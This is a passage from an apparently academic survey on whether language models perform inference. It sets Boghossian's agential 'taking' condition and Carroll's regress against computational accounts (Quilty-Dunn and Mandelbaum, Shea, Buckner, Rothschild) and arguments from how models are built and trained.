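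Allowing taking to be tacit also weakens Boghossian's position on machines. A step-by-step description of a language model includes no moment at which anything takes the premises to support the conclusion. But the person making the rain inference doesn't notice such a moment either. If she can take the premises to support the conclusion without noticing, a critic can't show that a machine lacks taking just by pointing out that the engineers' description omits it. Boghossian's own reason for excluding machines is that we don't hold them responsible.

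### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to grant that the conclusion follows. The tortoise writes this down as one more premise and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Boghossian recognises that his own condition leads to the same trouble if taking is a belief. Suppose a student is about to infer that whales have kidneys:

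1. She believes that all whales are mammals (A) and that all mammals have kidneys (B). Her conclusion will be that all whales have kidneys (Z).
2. By the taking condition, she must take A and B to support Z. If taking is a belief, she believes C: if A and B are true, then Z is true.
3. C has to help bring her to Z. If it does so as a premise, she is now inferring Z from A, B and C.
4. By the taking condition again, she must take A, B and C to support Z. So she believes D: if A, B and C are true, then Z is true.
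5. D now joins the premises, and she needs a further belief about A, B, C and D. The list has no end, and she never gets to Z.

Boghossian points out that it doesn't help to treat C as a background belief instead of a premise. A premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases her conclusion on it, and basing is what the account was supposed to explain.

A second regress concerns how the student came to believe C in the first place. McHugh and Way give the example of a detective who takes the fingerprints on a weapon to support the conclusion that the butler did it. She can see the fingerprints but not that they support the conclusion, so she would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons. This further inference needs a taking of its own. Boghossian calls this the ingress regress because it concerns how a thinker gets into the state of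 taking. He calls Carroll's the egress regress because it concerns how she gets from that state to the conclusion.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that having an unconscious mechanism do the taking changes nothing unless the mechanism has a different structure. The taking could be any state, in the person or in a part of her, that carries the information that the step is in order. If the information is general ("steps of this kind are fine"), the system has to apply it to the step at hand, which is an inference. If it is specific ("this step is fine"), the system needs a new state for each of the endlessly many inferences it can make. It would have to derive each state from something general, which is also an inference. Wright observes that no finite system is any better than a person at completing an infinite series of tasks. A language model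 with a separate module for checking whether conclusions follow would run into the same regress if the module's checks also had to meet the taking condition.

### Rules, intuitions and acts

Defenders of the condition therefore can't treat taking as a further belief. Perhaps taking premises to support a conclusion is a way of following a rule. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* describes an intuitive account on which you follow a rule if you intend to conform to it and act on that intention. But the intention is general, and you still have to apply it to each case.

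In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris shows that applying a rule Boghossian once formulated requires the kind of inference the rule was meant to explain. Roughly, the rule is that if you may rationally believe p and also "if p then q", you may believe q. A thinker who applies this to Socrates would have to reason as follows. If I may believe that Socrates is human, and that if he is human he is mortal, then I may believe that he is mortal. I may believe those two things. So I may believe that he is mortal. This reasoning is itself a *modus ponens* inference.

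The regress stops if following a rule is just being disposed to go from certain premises to certain conclusions. McHugh and Way like such accounts, but add that they neither require taking nor support the claim that it is required. Valaris reports that Boghossian ended up treating rule-following as a basic capacity that nobody can analyse. That also stops the regress, but if nobody can say what following a rule consists in, it is hard to show that a machine isn't doing it.

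By 2018 Boghossian preferred to say that the taking comes from an intuition, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true. Intuitions, unlike beliefs, don't need justifying, so the ingress regress never starts. To explain how the taking then leads to the conclusion, he compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention controls his shot without his having to infer anything.

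Smithies thinks the player does infer. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, and combining that belief with his conditional intention has the form of *modus ponens*, however fast he does it. If Smithies is right, the regress returns. But if Boghossian is right that the player doesn't infer, then a general state can rationally guide a particular step without any further taking, and Wright had already asked why inference itself couldn't be a step of that kind. It is hard to see how a defender of the taking condition could answer him.

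Valaris raises a different objection to the view that taking is an intuition, or seeming. Suppose Tom believes that certain spots on the face are a demon's mark and that anyone who has them will soon die. When he sees them on Bob, he concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they do support Tom's conclusion, and it seems to him that they do. Yet his conclusion isn't justified, because he has no good reason to take the spots as support for it. We can't give this explanation if taking is just a seeming, because seemings are neither rational nor irrational.

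Others hold that taking the premises to support the conclusion is part of the act of inferring. On Tegtmeyer's reading of Kant, for example, a thinker who holds the premises together thereby grasps that the conclusion must be true. No separate act of taking has to come before the inference, so there is no regress. But McHugh and Way distinguish the claim that anyone who infers takes her premises to support her conclusion from the claim that she infers *because* she takes them to support it. If she takes them to support it simply in virtue of inferring it, only the first claim is true of her. Her taking then can't explain why she drew the conclusion, so it can't be what distinguishes her from Wilt.

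In *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, Peacocke (2026) keeps the requirement that a thinker who reasons deductively must take the premises to support the conclusion, but reformulates it in terms of mental action. He introduces two relations, one between the contents of thoughts and one in the psychology of mental action. He argues that these relations, when properly coordinated, explain what it is to make a deductive inference.

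Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, treats this as an attempt to replace the taking belief with a special kind of attitude, and he doubts that any such replacement works. He relies on Eric Marcus's point that if an inference needs an attitude to support it, that attitude needs support too, whether it is a belief, an intuition or something new. But the point applies only if taking is an attitude towards a proposition. If Peacocke can show that taking consists wholly in how the thinker acts, he may avoid the objection. The case against machines would then depend on what counts as a mental action, and on whether a language model performs any.

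### Inference without taking

Wright concludes that the condition should be dropped. He proposes that a thinker infers q from some premises when she accepts them, moves to accept q, and does so for the reason that she accepts them. If a woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge and heads for the kitchen, her desire and her belief are her reasons for going. She need not think that they are good reasons, and a child or a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

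Wright adds that the premises must be the whole explanation of why someone accepts the conclusion. Someone who comes to believe in God because the belief would be worth having, as in Pascal's Wager, has a desire among her reasons and so isn't inferring. Wilt isn't inferring either, because the lettuce is not his reason for the forecast. Wright admits that he has no analysis of what it is to do something for one reason rather than another. This is a large gap, but Boghossian has it too, since he has to say what it is to draw a conclusion *because* of a taking.

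Boghossian has other arguments for the taking condition, and McHugh and Way answer them one by one. It would be very odd to say "p, so q, but p doesn't support q", much as it is odd in G. E. Moore's paradox to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Boghossian thinks the taking condition explains this oddity, because the speaker denies what she takes to be true. Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), holds that a theory of inference should have to explain the oddity rather than satisfy the taking condition.

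McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to say "p, but I have no reason to believe p", even though believing p doesn't involve believing that you have a reason to. If it did, that second belief would involve a third, and so on without end. So a state of mind can be plainly irrational without containing two contradictory beliefs, and inferring q from p while denying that p supports q may be another example.

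Boghossian also points out that a mathematician minds if you tell her that her inference isn't deductively valid, while a scientist may not. He explains this by saying that the mathematician takes her premises to guarantee her conclusion and the scientist takes hers only to make it likely. McHugh and Way accept this explanation of the two cases. But someone can also reason with no view on which of these her premises do, so the example doesn't show that all inference involves taking.

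His last argument is that no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms, because she couldn't take the axioms to support it. McHugh and Way ask why she couldn't. Perhaps there are limits to how irrational anyone can be, but those limits would also explain why she can't make the inference, without any appeal to what she takes the axioms to support.

McHugh and Way keep the weaker claim that someone who infers *treats* her premises as if they supported her conclusion. Treating, as they use the word, doesn't require representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. You can treat a stranger in a way that would be appropriate only if he were dangerous, without representing him as dangerous.

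Smithies objects that the condition excludes things we plainly know. You go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and you wake up knowing that she will. Boghossian could call this an intuition caused by your background beliefs. Smithies replies that you know she will cancel only if you already knew the forecast and her habits, and that lucky guesses wouldn't have been enough. The new belief therefore depends on the old ones both for its existence and for its status as knowledge, and Smithies thinks only inference explains this.

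### Children and animals

A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Smithies thinks she has inferred that her father is home, though she knows only a few words and has no concept of evidence supporting a conclusion. A dog that hears its owner at the door and fetches a ball seems to have done something similar. *Who is a Reasoner?* cites an experiment in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied her only if they had seen that her hands were free. They seem to have reasoned that she would have used her hands if that would have worked.

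Boghossian has to deny that the dog reasons, and he does deny that Kornblith's piping plover does. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless. Boghossian says it is hard to see how a plover could have done otherwise in the sense that mental action requires. Smithies answers that this proves too much, because we don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for their *actions* either, and they still act for reasons. They lack the ability to reflect on their reasons, but one can have a reason without being able to reflect on it.

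Melis tries to save the taking condition from this objection by treating taking as unreflective. He starts from a task that Josep Call gave to great apes. An experimenter showed each ape two empty cups, hid a reward in one of them behind a screen, then removed the screen and showed the ape that one cup was empty. Many of the apes immediately chose the other cup without checking it. They behaved as if they had reasoned "It's in this one or that one, and it isn't in this one, so it's in that one", and control experiments counted against explanations by association.

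Melis suggests that an ape takes its evidence to support a conclusion if it has the right dispositions. It wouldn't draw the conclusion from premises that gave no reasonable support, and it would give the conclusion up if it lost a premise. Sam, who can't stand Real Madrid, fails this test. He hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams did play each other that day, but he would have drawn the same conclusion from almost anything.

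The other requirement concerns the ape's own point of view. Melis appeals to what psychologists call feelings of rightness, which signal how smoothly thinking is going. In one kind of experiment, people and animals learn to classify patterns as dense or sparse, with a penalty for mistakes. When they can skip a trial, they skip mainly the borderline cases, apparently because they feel unsure. If a similar feeling accompanies inference, it could encourage a thinker to draw a conclusion or discourage them from doing so. The feeling isn't an attitude towards any proposition, so it wouldn't add a premise, and Carroll's regress wouldn't start.

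The feelings are the weaker part of this proposal. Melis cites experiments suggesting that feelings of rightness track how plausible a conclusion is more closely than whether it follows from the premises, and he claims only that they give rough guidance in simple cases. So the proposal relies mainly on the dispositions to connect the conclusion to the premises, and an experimenter can test for dispositions in a machine as well as in an ape. If the feelings are also necessary, a language model can take premises to support a conclusion only if it feels something.

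### The argument against language models

With the condition in place, the agential theorist can argue as follows:

1. A thinker infers a conclusion only if her premises are her reason for it, and not merely its cause.
2. Her premises are her reason for the conclusion only if she takes them to support it and draws it because of that.
3. To do this is to perform a mental act, which the thinker controls and for which we can hold her responsible.
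4. A language model only turns representations into other representations by a fixed procedure, and it performs no such act.
5. So a language model does not infer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that language models infer has to reject at least one of them.

Wright, McHugh and Way, and Smithies reject premise 2. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a model contains anything that functions as taking. Carroll's regress is a good reason to reject premise 2 if taking has to be an attitude towards the proposition that the premises support the conclusion, but a poor one if Melis or Peacocke can explain taking in some other way. The King of Spain example doesn't undermine premise 2, because it shows only that taking isn't enough for inference.

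Richard's vice-president and Smithies's toddlers count against premise 3. So does Melis's account, on which an ape could take one thing to support another without being answerable for it, although Melis keeps premise 2. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give the agential theorist some support. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can give reasons or evaluate them in discourse. But their argument is about conversation, and it is plausible that the toddler has a reason for believing her father is home even though she can't take part in an exchange of reasons.

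People who accept the first three premises can still deny premise 4. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that rules built into a mind are enough for an implicit kind of taking, so a model might qualify if training has given it such rules. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* identifies responsibility with capacities that engineers could build into a system and test for, in particular the capacity to hold normative commitments. If that is right, we may refrain from holding machines responsible today because of what present machines are like, or only out of habit, rather than because of something true of all machines.

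Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they have no attitudes towards claims about propositions. He said a robot can't ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and then let the answer guide what it believes. Language models have made this view harder to defend, because a model will readily write "Does that follow?" in the middle of its working and then write an answer. Anyone defending premise 4 on Pettit's grounds now has to say either that such sentences don't express an attitude the model holds or that they don't guide what it concludes.

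None of these critics rejects premise 1. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that language models fail it directly, which would make premises 2 and 3 unnecessary. The paper describes models that act correctly while giving faulty explanations, and others that diagnose a problem correctly but fail to fix it. It concludes that their outputs lack proper basing.

A model that gives a faulty explanation may still have based its answer on the premises and only misdescribed what produced it. Smithies points out that adults often act for one reason while believing they are acting for another, and they are still acting for a reason. Showing that a model's answer isn't based on its premises would require showing that the premises don't produce the answer, or that they produce it only in the way the lettuce produced Wilt's forecast.

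## The argument that computation is enough

Wilt's belief about the lettuce caused his football forecast, but no rule connected the two. Defenders of the computational view think this missing rule distinguishes him from someone who infers, and that inferring does not require taking a premise to support the conclusion. Their view rests on the idea that a formal procedure can conform to what symbols mean even though it operates only on their shape and order. It does this if its rules lead only to conclusions that follow from the premises.

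Suppose a program keeps a list of sentences. Whenever the list contains both a sentence of the form "If A, then B" and the sentence A, the program adds B. Given "If it is raining, then the streets are wet" and "It is raining", it adds "The streets are wet". Given "If the string is slack, then the note is flat" and "The string is slack", it adds "The note is flat". The program follows the same steps both times and has no information about weather or music.

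This is *modus ponens*. Logicians usually count "if p, then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. Of the four ways in which p and q can be true or false, only one makes both "if p, then q" and "p" true, and q is also true in that case. So the program never derives a false sentence from true ones, even though it only compares strings of letters.

Some rules apply only to a particular subject. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system built to go straight from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". The system follows a rule, but the rule works only because rain makes streets wet. They reserve the word "inference" for steps that follow a logical rule, which would work for any subject.

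### Three conditions

For such a step to be a "bare inferential transition" (with "transition" in its loose sense), the change from thought A to thought B has to meet three conditions:

1. A and B are both language-like (their word is "discursive").
2. A rule built into the system applies to A because of A's structure, and B has the structure that the rule calls for.
3. No other factor intervenes to produce B.

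A language-like representation has a right way to be divided into parts. "All whales are mammals" divides into "all", "whales", "are" and "mammals", not "all wha" and "les are mam". A photograph of a whale has no such division, because wherever you cut it, each piece still shows part of the scene. This condition applies to a system's internal states, so an English prompt isn't enough for a language model to meet it. A tokenizer that splits words in odd places doesn't rule it out either, because the vectors in later layers may still have the right parts.

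For the whale syllogism, the second condition requires a rule that leads from "All A are B" and "All B have C" to "All A have C". The rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, the system produces a thought of the third form whenever it has thoughts of the first two. The system doesn't have to state the rule to itself, because requiring that would start Carroll's regress. "Other things being equal" allows exceptions for limited memory or brain damage, but not for contrary beliefs and desires. If you want to get fit and believe that running would make you fit, you may still not run because you hate getting wet, but no such wish could stop a built-in rule from operating.

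A student might have both premises in mind and the rule built in, but think of kidneys only because her biology teacher mentioned them whenever he mentioned whales. The third condition excludes this case because she has the right thought without having inferred it.

The first condition is the most contestable, because it presupposes what format reasoning needs. Wu (2026), in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, replaces it with four properties that a system could have in any format. The system must be able to pick out "whales" in a premise and put "cats" in its place. It must keep the meaning of "mammals" the same in both premises. It must preserve the chain from whales through mammals to the conclusion, and it must distinguish "All whales are mammals" from "All mammals are whales". Wu thinks deduction needs all four in full, while generalising from examples needs much less. The four properties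 are necessary for reasoning, but a system could have them all and still not reason.

Some evidence suggests that people follow logical rules without noticing. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people saw a sentence of the form "If p, then q" for two and a half seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of it. This primed them for q. When the experimenters flashed q instead, it didn't prime them for p. If people had merely associated p and q because both appeared in the sentence, the priming should have worked in both directions.

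Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's other example is a student, Marcus, who goes through brutal hazing to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than someone who joined a similar one without hazing. If he only formed associations, the hazing should have made him like the fraternity less. They think he reasons unconsciously that he would be stupid to suffer so much for a mediocre club, that he isn't stupid, and that the club must therefore be excellent. The effect disappears in people who have come to think they are stupid, as it should if they have lost the premise that they aren't. The flashed sentences are better evidence, though, because the experimenters supplied the premises, while psychologists have had to infer Marcus's.

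Inferences and associations also change in different ways. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you've been deceived about them all your life, you stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But you would still associate bananas with yellow until you had repeatedly seen one without the other. This test gives a mixed result for language models. Training changes their weights through repeated exposure, rather like conditioning, but a single sentence in the prompt can change their answers at once.

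### Getting "taking" out of a rule

Boghossian could reply that all this describes things that happen in a thinker, but leaves out her taking the premises to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a built-in rule already does much of what he wants taking to do. Two people might both think that it is raining and that if it is raining the streets are wet, and then think that the streets are wet. The first reaches that thought by association, and his thoughts merely happen to fit *modus ponens*. The second reaches it because *modus ponens* is built into her central cognitive system. The rule guides only her, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum regard this guidance as enough for her to appreciate the rule implicitly.

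To account for explicit taking, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a disposition to endorse the inferential step. They describe a logician who has convinced herself that *modus ponens* is invalid. The rule is still built into her mind, so she goes from the premises to the conclusion, but she doesn't endorse the step. On their account, someone who does endorse it is disposed to think "It is raining, *therefore* the streets are wet". Unlike "*If* it is raining, the streets are wet", this thought commits the thinker to the truth of both parts. They call steps that a thinker is disposed to endorse "rich inferential transitions", and these needn't be conscious either.

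Boghossian asked for more than a disposition to think "therefore". On his account, taking the premises to support the conclusion helps to produce the conclusion. The disposition plays no such role. The built-in rule produces the conclusion, as it does in the logician who rejects the step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that drawing a conclusion is not an intentional act. They find it hard to imagine a mind like ours attending to "p" and "if p, then q" without distraction and deciding not to conclude q.

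A biologist who finds a healthy whale without kidneys may seem to decide not to draw the conclusion that follows from her premises, that this whale has kidneys. Defenders of the view that computation is enough could answer that the thought does occur to her and that she then rejects it, along with one of the premises. But then the rule of inference explains only which thoughts occur to her, and something else has to explain which ones she accepts.

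### One procedure for whales and meerkats

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) makes a similar distinction without requiring logic or language-like thoughts. Shea calls a step in a computation "faithful" to content if true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular things its input and output represent. For example, a network trained to label pictures may label some shapes "train" and others "cherry", but you can infer almost nothing about how it should treat cherries from how it should treat trains.

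In logical inference, by contrast, the same procedure is right whatever the inputs are about. If you know what to conclude from "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man", you also know what to conclude from "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat". Shea calls such computations non-content-specific.

People can get from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" in two ways. They might apply a general rule to the premise "All whales are mammals", or they might have a direct link between the two concepts that needs no general premise. Shea treats the direct link as a content-specific step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a similar step, from "Apples are red" to "Apples are coloured", is an inference only if you also have the thought that red things are coloured and use it. Otherwise, they say, it is an association.

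But much of what Shea counts as non-content-specific wouldn't satisfy Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Some game-playing programs store a record of every position they encounter and compare each new position with the stored ones to estimate how good a move is. They measure similarity the same way for every position, so the computation is non-content-specific. But it follows no rule of logic, and the records need not have sentence-like parts.

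The distinction also depends on the level of description. A neural network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever it is processing, so every network would qualify at that level. Shea therefore applies the distinction to the patterns of activity that represent trains or whales. To apply it to a language model, researchers would have to find the patterns that represent the premises and test whether the model combines them in the same way when the premises are about violins.

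### Lions, giraffes and the lower bound

Cameron Buckner's 2017 paper *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* proposes a less demanding standard. One of his examples concerns lions, which generally leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can crush a skull. But *Do animals think rationally?* (Kever, 2017) describes Buckner's report that lions in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve have learned that giraffes can get stuck or trip in a sandy river bed, which makes them suitable prey. A lion could work this out without sentences or logic, by noticing that a giraffe in deep sand resembles other animals that can't defend themselves and treating it the same way.

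According to Millière and Buckner, inference can consist in sorting things by similarity, using representations more like maps or models than sentences. Rules of thumb that suit an animal's environment can take the place of logic.

The story doesn't rule out that the lions simply learned to associate giraffes in sand with food. Buckner relies more on a review of animal research, from which he concludes that some animals have a "subjective, internal signal" of their confidence in an option and can use it to choose. If he is right, those animals do more than respond to whatever has brought rewards before.

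According to Millière and Buckner, a language model would reason in this minimal sense if it changed its vectors using general procedures that respond to structure, and didn't just activate memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. They don't mention confidence here, so a model could meet their standard and still lack the confidence signal that Buckner relied on for animals.

Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, are more permissive still. They count any transition from input and current representations to an output representation as inference if we can assess it as rational given information that matters to the organism. They reply to the objection that this includes mere association by arguing that brute causation and conscious reasoning in words lie on a continuum with no sharp boundary. Even if they are right, it is hard to say where a language model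 falls on that continuum, because they judge rationality partly by the inferrer's goals and energy needs, and a language model has no obvious counterpart to an animal's need for food.

### Judging by results

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, writes that once we see that language models don't just parrot their training data, the conclusion that they can perform inference "needs little argument". He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. ChatGPT took for granted that the roll was lying on its side, and answered that it would move towards the low side and might fall off if nothing stopped it. Rothschild argues that models can't generally be copying such answers, because no training set is big enough to contain every question they can handle together with its answer.

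For inference, he requires only that a system produce sensible conclusions, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and he says that people who demand the right mental states or intentions are using "reason" in a different sense. He argues that a system that takes in sentences expressing information and returns more of them can be seen as performing inference, and that what matters is how good the inferences are. By this standard, even a fluent but foolish program infers, though very badly. In his example, such a program is asked why different US states have different birds as mascots and answers that birds build nests in many states.

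Given this notion, Rothschild's conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't conflict with anything Boghossian says. It also doesn't settle everything Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to know, because a model that reached "kidneys" by association would have given the same reasonable answer as one that followed a logical rule. But Rothschild's standard covers the toilet roll example more easily than theirs does, because the answer there is only probable. For probable conclusions, they rely on models of the mind that attach probabilities to language-like thoughts, and they don't work out the details.

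The accounts demand quite different things of a language model:

| Account | What the model would need | What it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, bare inference | Language-like internal states, and a built-in logical rule that produces the conclusion because of their structure | Consciousness, or any belief about the rule |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, rich inference | All of that, and a disposition to think "premises, therefore conclusion" | Consciousness |
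| Shea, non-content-specific computation | One procedure that is right for whales and violins alike, applied to the states that represent them | Logic and language-like states |
| Wu, deduction | Separable parts, stable meanings, relations that survive each step, and sensitivity to arrangement | Any particular format |
| Buckner's lower bound, as Millière and Buckner apply it | General procedures over its vectors that respond to structure, beyond memorised pairs | Language-like states and strict logic |
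| Laukaityte and Colombo | Changes of state that we can assess as rational, given information that matters to an organism | Language, logical rules and consciousness |
| Rothschild | Reasonable conclusions on many subjects, without mere copying | Any particular internal process |

### The pocket calculator

If you type 17 + 25 into a pocket calculator, it displays 42. It uses the same procedure whether you are adding apples or debts, and it is more reliable than most people. If following the right kind of rule is enough for inference, the calculator seems to infer. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the computational view.

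A defender can reply that neither "17 + 25" nor "42" is a claim that could be true or false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's central cases all involve full claims, though they leave open whether a step between thoughts that fall short of full claims, such as from BROWN COW to COW, is an inference. This reply does little to help the defender, because an engineer could easily put the *modus ponens* program into a pocket device and run it on whole sentences.

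A more promising claim is that the sentences mean nothing to the device. Its user reads "The string is slack" as being about a violin, but the device would work just as well if she used the same words as a code for troop movements. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that the thoughts in an inference have meaning as well as structure, so on their account a device whose symbols have meaning only for its users isn't making inferences. But we need a theory of meaning to tell which devices those are, and we would need the same theory to tell whether a language model's vectors are about whales.

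The device also has no other beliefs for a conclusion to affect. Suppose you believe that a note is flat, and then learn that the string is tight and that if it is tight, the note isn't flat. You conclude by *modus ponens* that the note isn't flat, and you change your mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this kind of case to explain how built-in rules make people responsive to reasons. A language model is a less clear case than a calculator, because each sentence in its context can affect how it processes the others.

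The defender can also accept that the calculator infers and deny that this matters. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say in a footnote that they are neutral on whether the thinker or only one of its subsystems follows a built-in rule. Inference in this sense might be very common and imply nothing about whether anyone is reasoning. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, holds that inference by a whole person typically involves more than a causal chain of thoughts, and suggests that it also involves a feeling that the conclusion follows. A calculator presumably has no such feeling. This reply is consistent, but it makes "language models infer" a much weaker claim than most people take it to be.

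### Whose rule is it?

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, whether a system infers depends on what it would do with other thoughts of the same form, not on where its rule came from. So the fact that an engineer chose a calculator's rule for addition and wired it in doesn't show that the calculator only carries out her reasoning. If the origin did matter, human inference would be in doubt too, because nobody chooses to have *modus ponens* built in, and the logician who rejects it can't get rid of it. The objection that a machine only carries out its engineer's reasoning is even weaker against language models, because nobody writes a rule for syllogisms into them.

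Language models raise a different problem for the definition, under which beliefs and desires aren't supposed to be able to switch off a built-in rule. Suppose a user tells a model to answer as if every syllogism were invalid, and it complies. If the instruction keeps the model from reaching a syllogism's conclusion at all, the rule looks more like a policy the model can drop than a part of its architecture. If the model reaches the conclusion but withholds it, the rule may be intact. One would have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

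### Mistakes and different outputs

If the calculator's battery is low and it displays 41 for 17 + 25, we would call that a mistake. But we could also say that the calculator is correctly following another rule, "add, and subtract one when the battery is low". Any series of outputs fits some rule, so a defender of the computational view has to explain what makes 41 wrong.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on the distinction between competence and performance. Someone with a certain kind of aphasia may still know English but be unable to produce a sentence. A system makes a performance error when its normal functioning is interrupted by another system or by something at a lower level, such as damage to neurons. They imagine a person who reasons by *modus ponens*, except that a blow to the head makes her conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow acts on her brain and not through her thoughts,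 so it isn't part of her rule. By the same reasoning, low voltage isn't part of the calculator's rule.

This also works for one kind of error in language models. With the invented scores used earlier, "kidneys" is by far the most probable word, but the program still picks "fins" about twice in a hundred runs. The random draw happens outside the network, so "fins" is a performance error. But if the network itself makes "fins" the most probable word, no component has failed, because the weights have done what they always do with that input. The defender then has to say that one part of the network, perhaps one that stores facts about sea animals, interfered with another that has the rule.

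She may be right, but she needs independent evidence of the interference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a built-in rule might describe only a small percentage of the steps a mind makes, if performance errors are systematic enough. Without a way to identify the rule independently of the answers, someone could excuse almost any number of wrong answers in this way.

A built-in rule doesn't have to be a good one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum leave open whether the logic of the mind is respectable and don't try to say when a conclusion is justified. If a mind had a built-in rule for inferring "p" from "if p, then q" and "q", it would be working properly every time it committed this fallacy. Many cases of bad reasoning can be explained without such a rule, though. A gambler who expects black after five reds may be correctly applying *modus ponens* to the false premise that if red has come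 up five times, black is due.

Shea's idea of faithfulness offers a standard that doesn't depend on how the system normally works. A procedure is faulty if it leads from truths to conclusions that are neither true nor likely to be. By this standard, the fallacious rule is faulty however regularly the system follows it, and a network that goes from the two whale premises to "fins" has gone wrong even if every part of it worked normally. But the standard requires the network's states to represent whales, mammals and fins, since otherwise there would be no truths to preserve.

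## Arguments from how language models are built and trained

A network that goes from the two whale premises to "fins" has made a mistake about whales only if its states are about whales. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, hold that a model's evidence would be about words instead, and conclude that it doesn't think at all. Others conclude from the same facts about how developers build and train models that models only associate, or only reproduce statistical regularities. If an argument of this kind worked, it would apply to every model of the same type, with no need for experiments on any of them.

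### Premises about words, conclusions about whales

Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument as follows:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The premises seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if language models don't think. In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of her inferences are correct, meaning that their premises entail or at least confirm their conclusions.

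The second premise relies on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Whales have kidneys" uses the word "whales" to talk about whales, while "'Whales' has six letters" mentions the word. According to Stoljar and Zhang, a model's premises would always be about words, specifically statistical patterns among tokens. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model would draw a conclusion about bananas from the probability of the word "bananas". If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

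A person reading a book about whales sees only letter shapes, but the premises she reasons from are still about whales. So the fact that a language model receives all its input as tokens does not by itself show that its premises are only about tokens.

Facts about words can also be evidence for facts about the world. A historian who finds "The harvest failed" in forty parish records has good evidence that the harvest failed. Similarly, the frequency of "whales have kidneys" in biology books is evidence that whales have kidneys. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the historian also believes that parish clerks usually wrote the truth, and that a model whose beliefs were all about tokens couldn't have a belief about clerks. This is a fair answer, but it makes the whole argument depend on the claim that a model's beliefs could only be about tokens.

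A related dispute is about the words a model produces. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that they have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that a model can't plausibly have. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words can refer to things. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. You can refer to someone you know almost nothing about, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to that person. If a model inherits such chains from its training text, "whales" in its output refers to whales. But even if a model's words do refer, that doesn't settle Stoljar and Zhang's premise, which is about the states the model would be reasoning from.

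Many philosophers hold that such a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. Pretraining selects states that help to predict tokens, which seems to give them a function only within language. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that later training changes this, because when people reward factually accurate answers, training favours states that help the model get facts about the world right. Raters may reward what they believe rather than what is true, but a rater who marks down "Whales have gills" is still applying a standard about whales.

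### A bad inference is still an inference

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise, which Stoljar and Zhang offer as a generalisation that allows for people's well-known biases. Stoljar and Zhang say that if we could never find a case in which a creature's premises supported its conclusion, we would do better to assume that it wasn't a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues ask why we shouldn't assume that it was a very irrational thinker. To be irrational is to make incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, as when a pupil gets a step wrong in maths, and anyone who infers is thinking.

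They find the same result in quite different theories of inference, such as Buckner's. Some lions hunt giraffes in sandy river beds, where the sand traps the giraffes' legs. Suppose one of these lions finds that a storm has left the sand slightly too thin for this, but she attacks anyway and gets kicked in the head. On Buckner's theory, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

A single step can be an inference even if its premises don't support its conclusion, but Stoljar and Zhang can accept this. Someone who makes one illegal move is still playing chess, but someone who never makes a legal move isn't. Similarly, a system whose premises never support its conclusions might not be making inferences at all.

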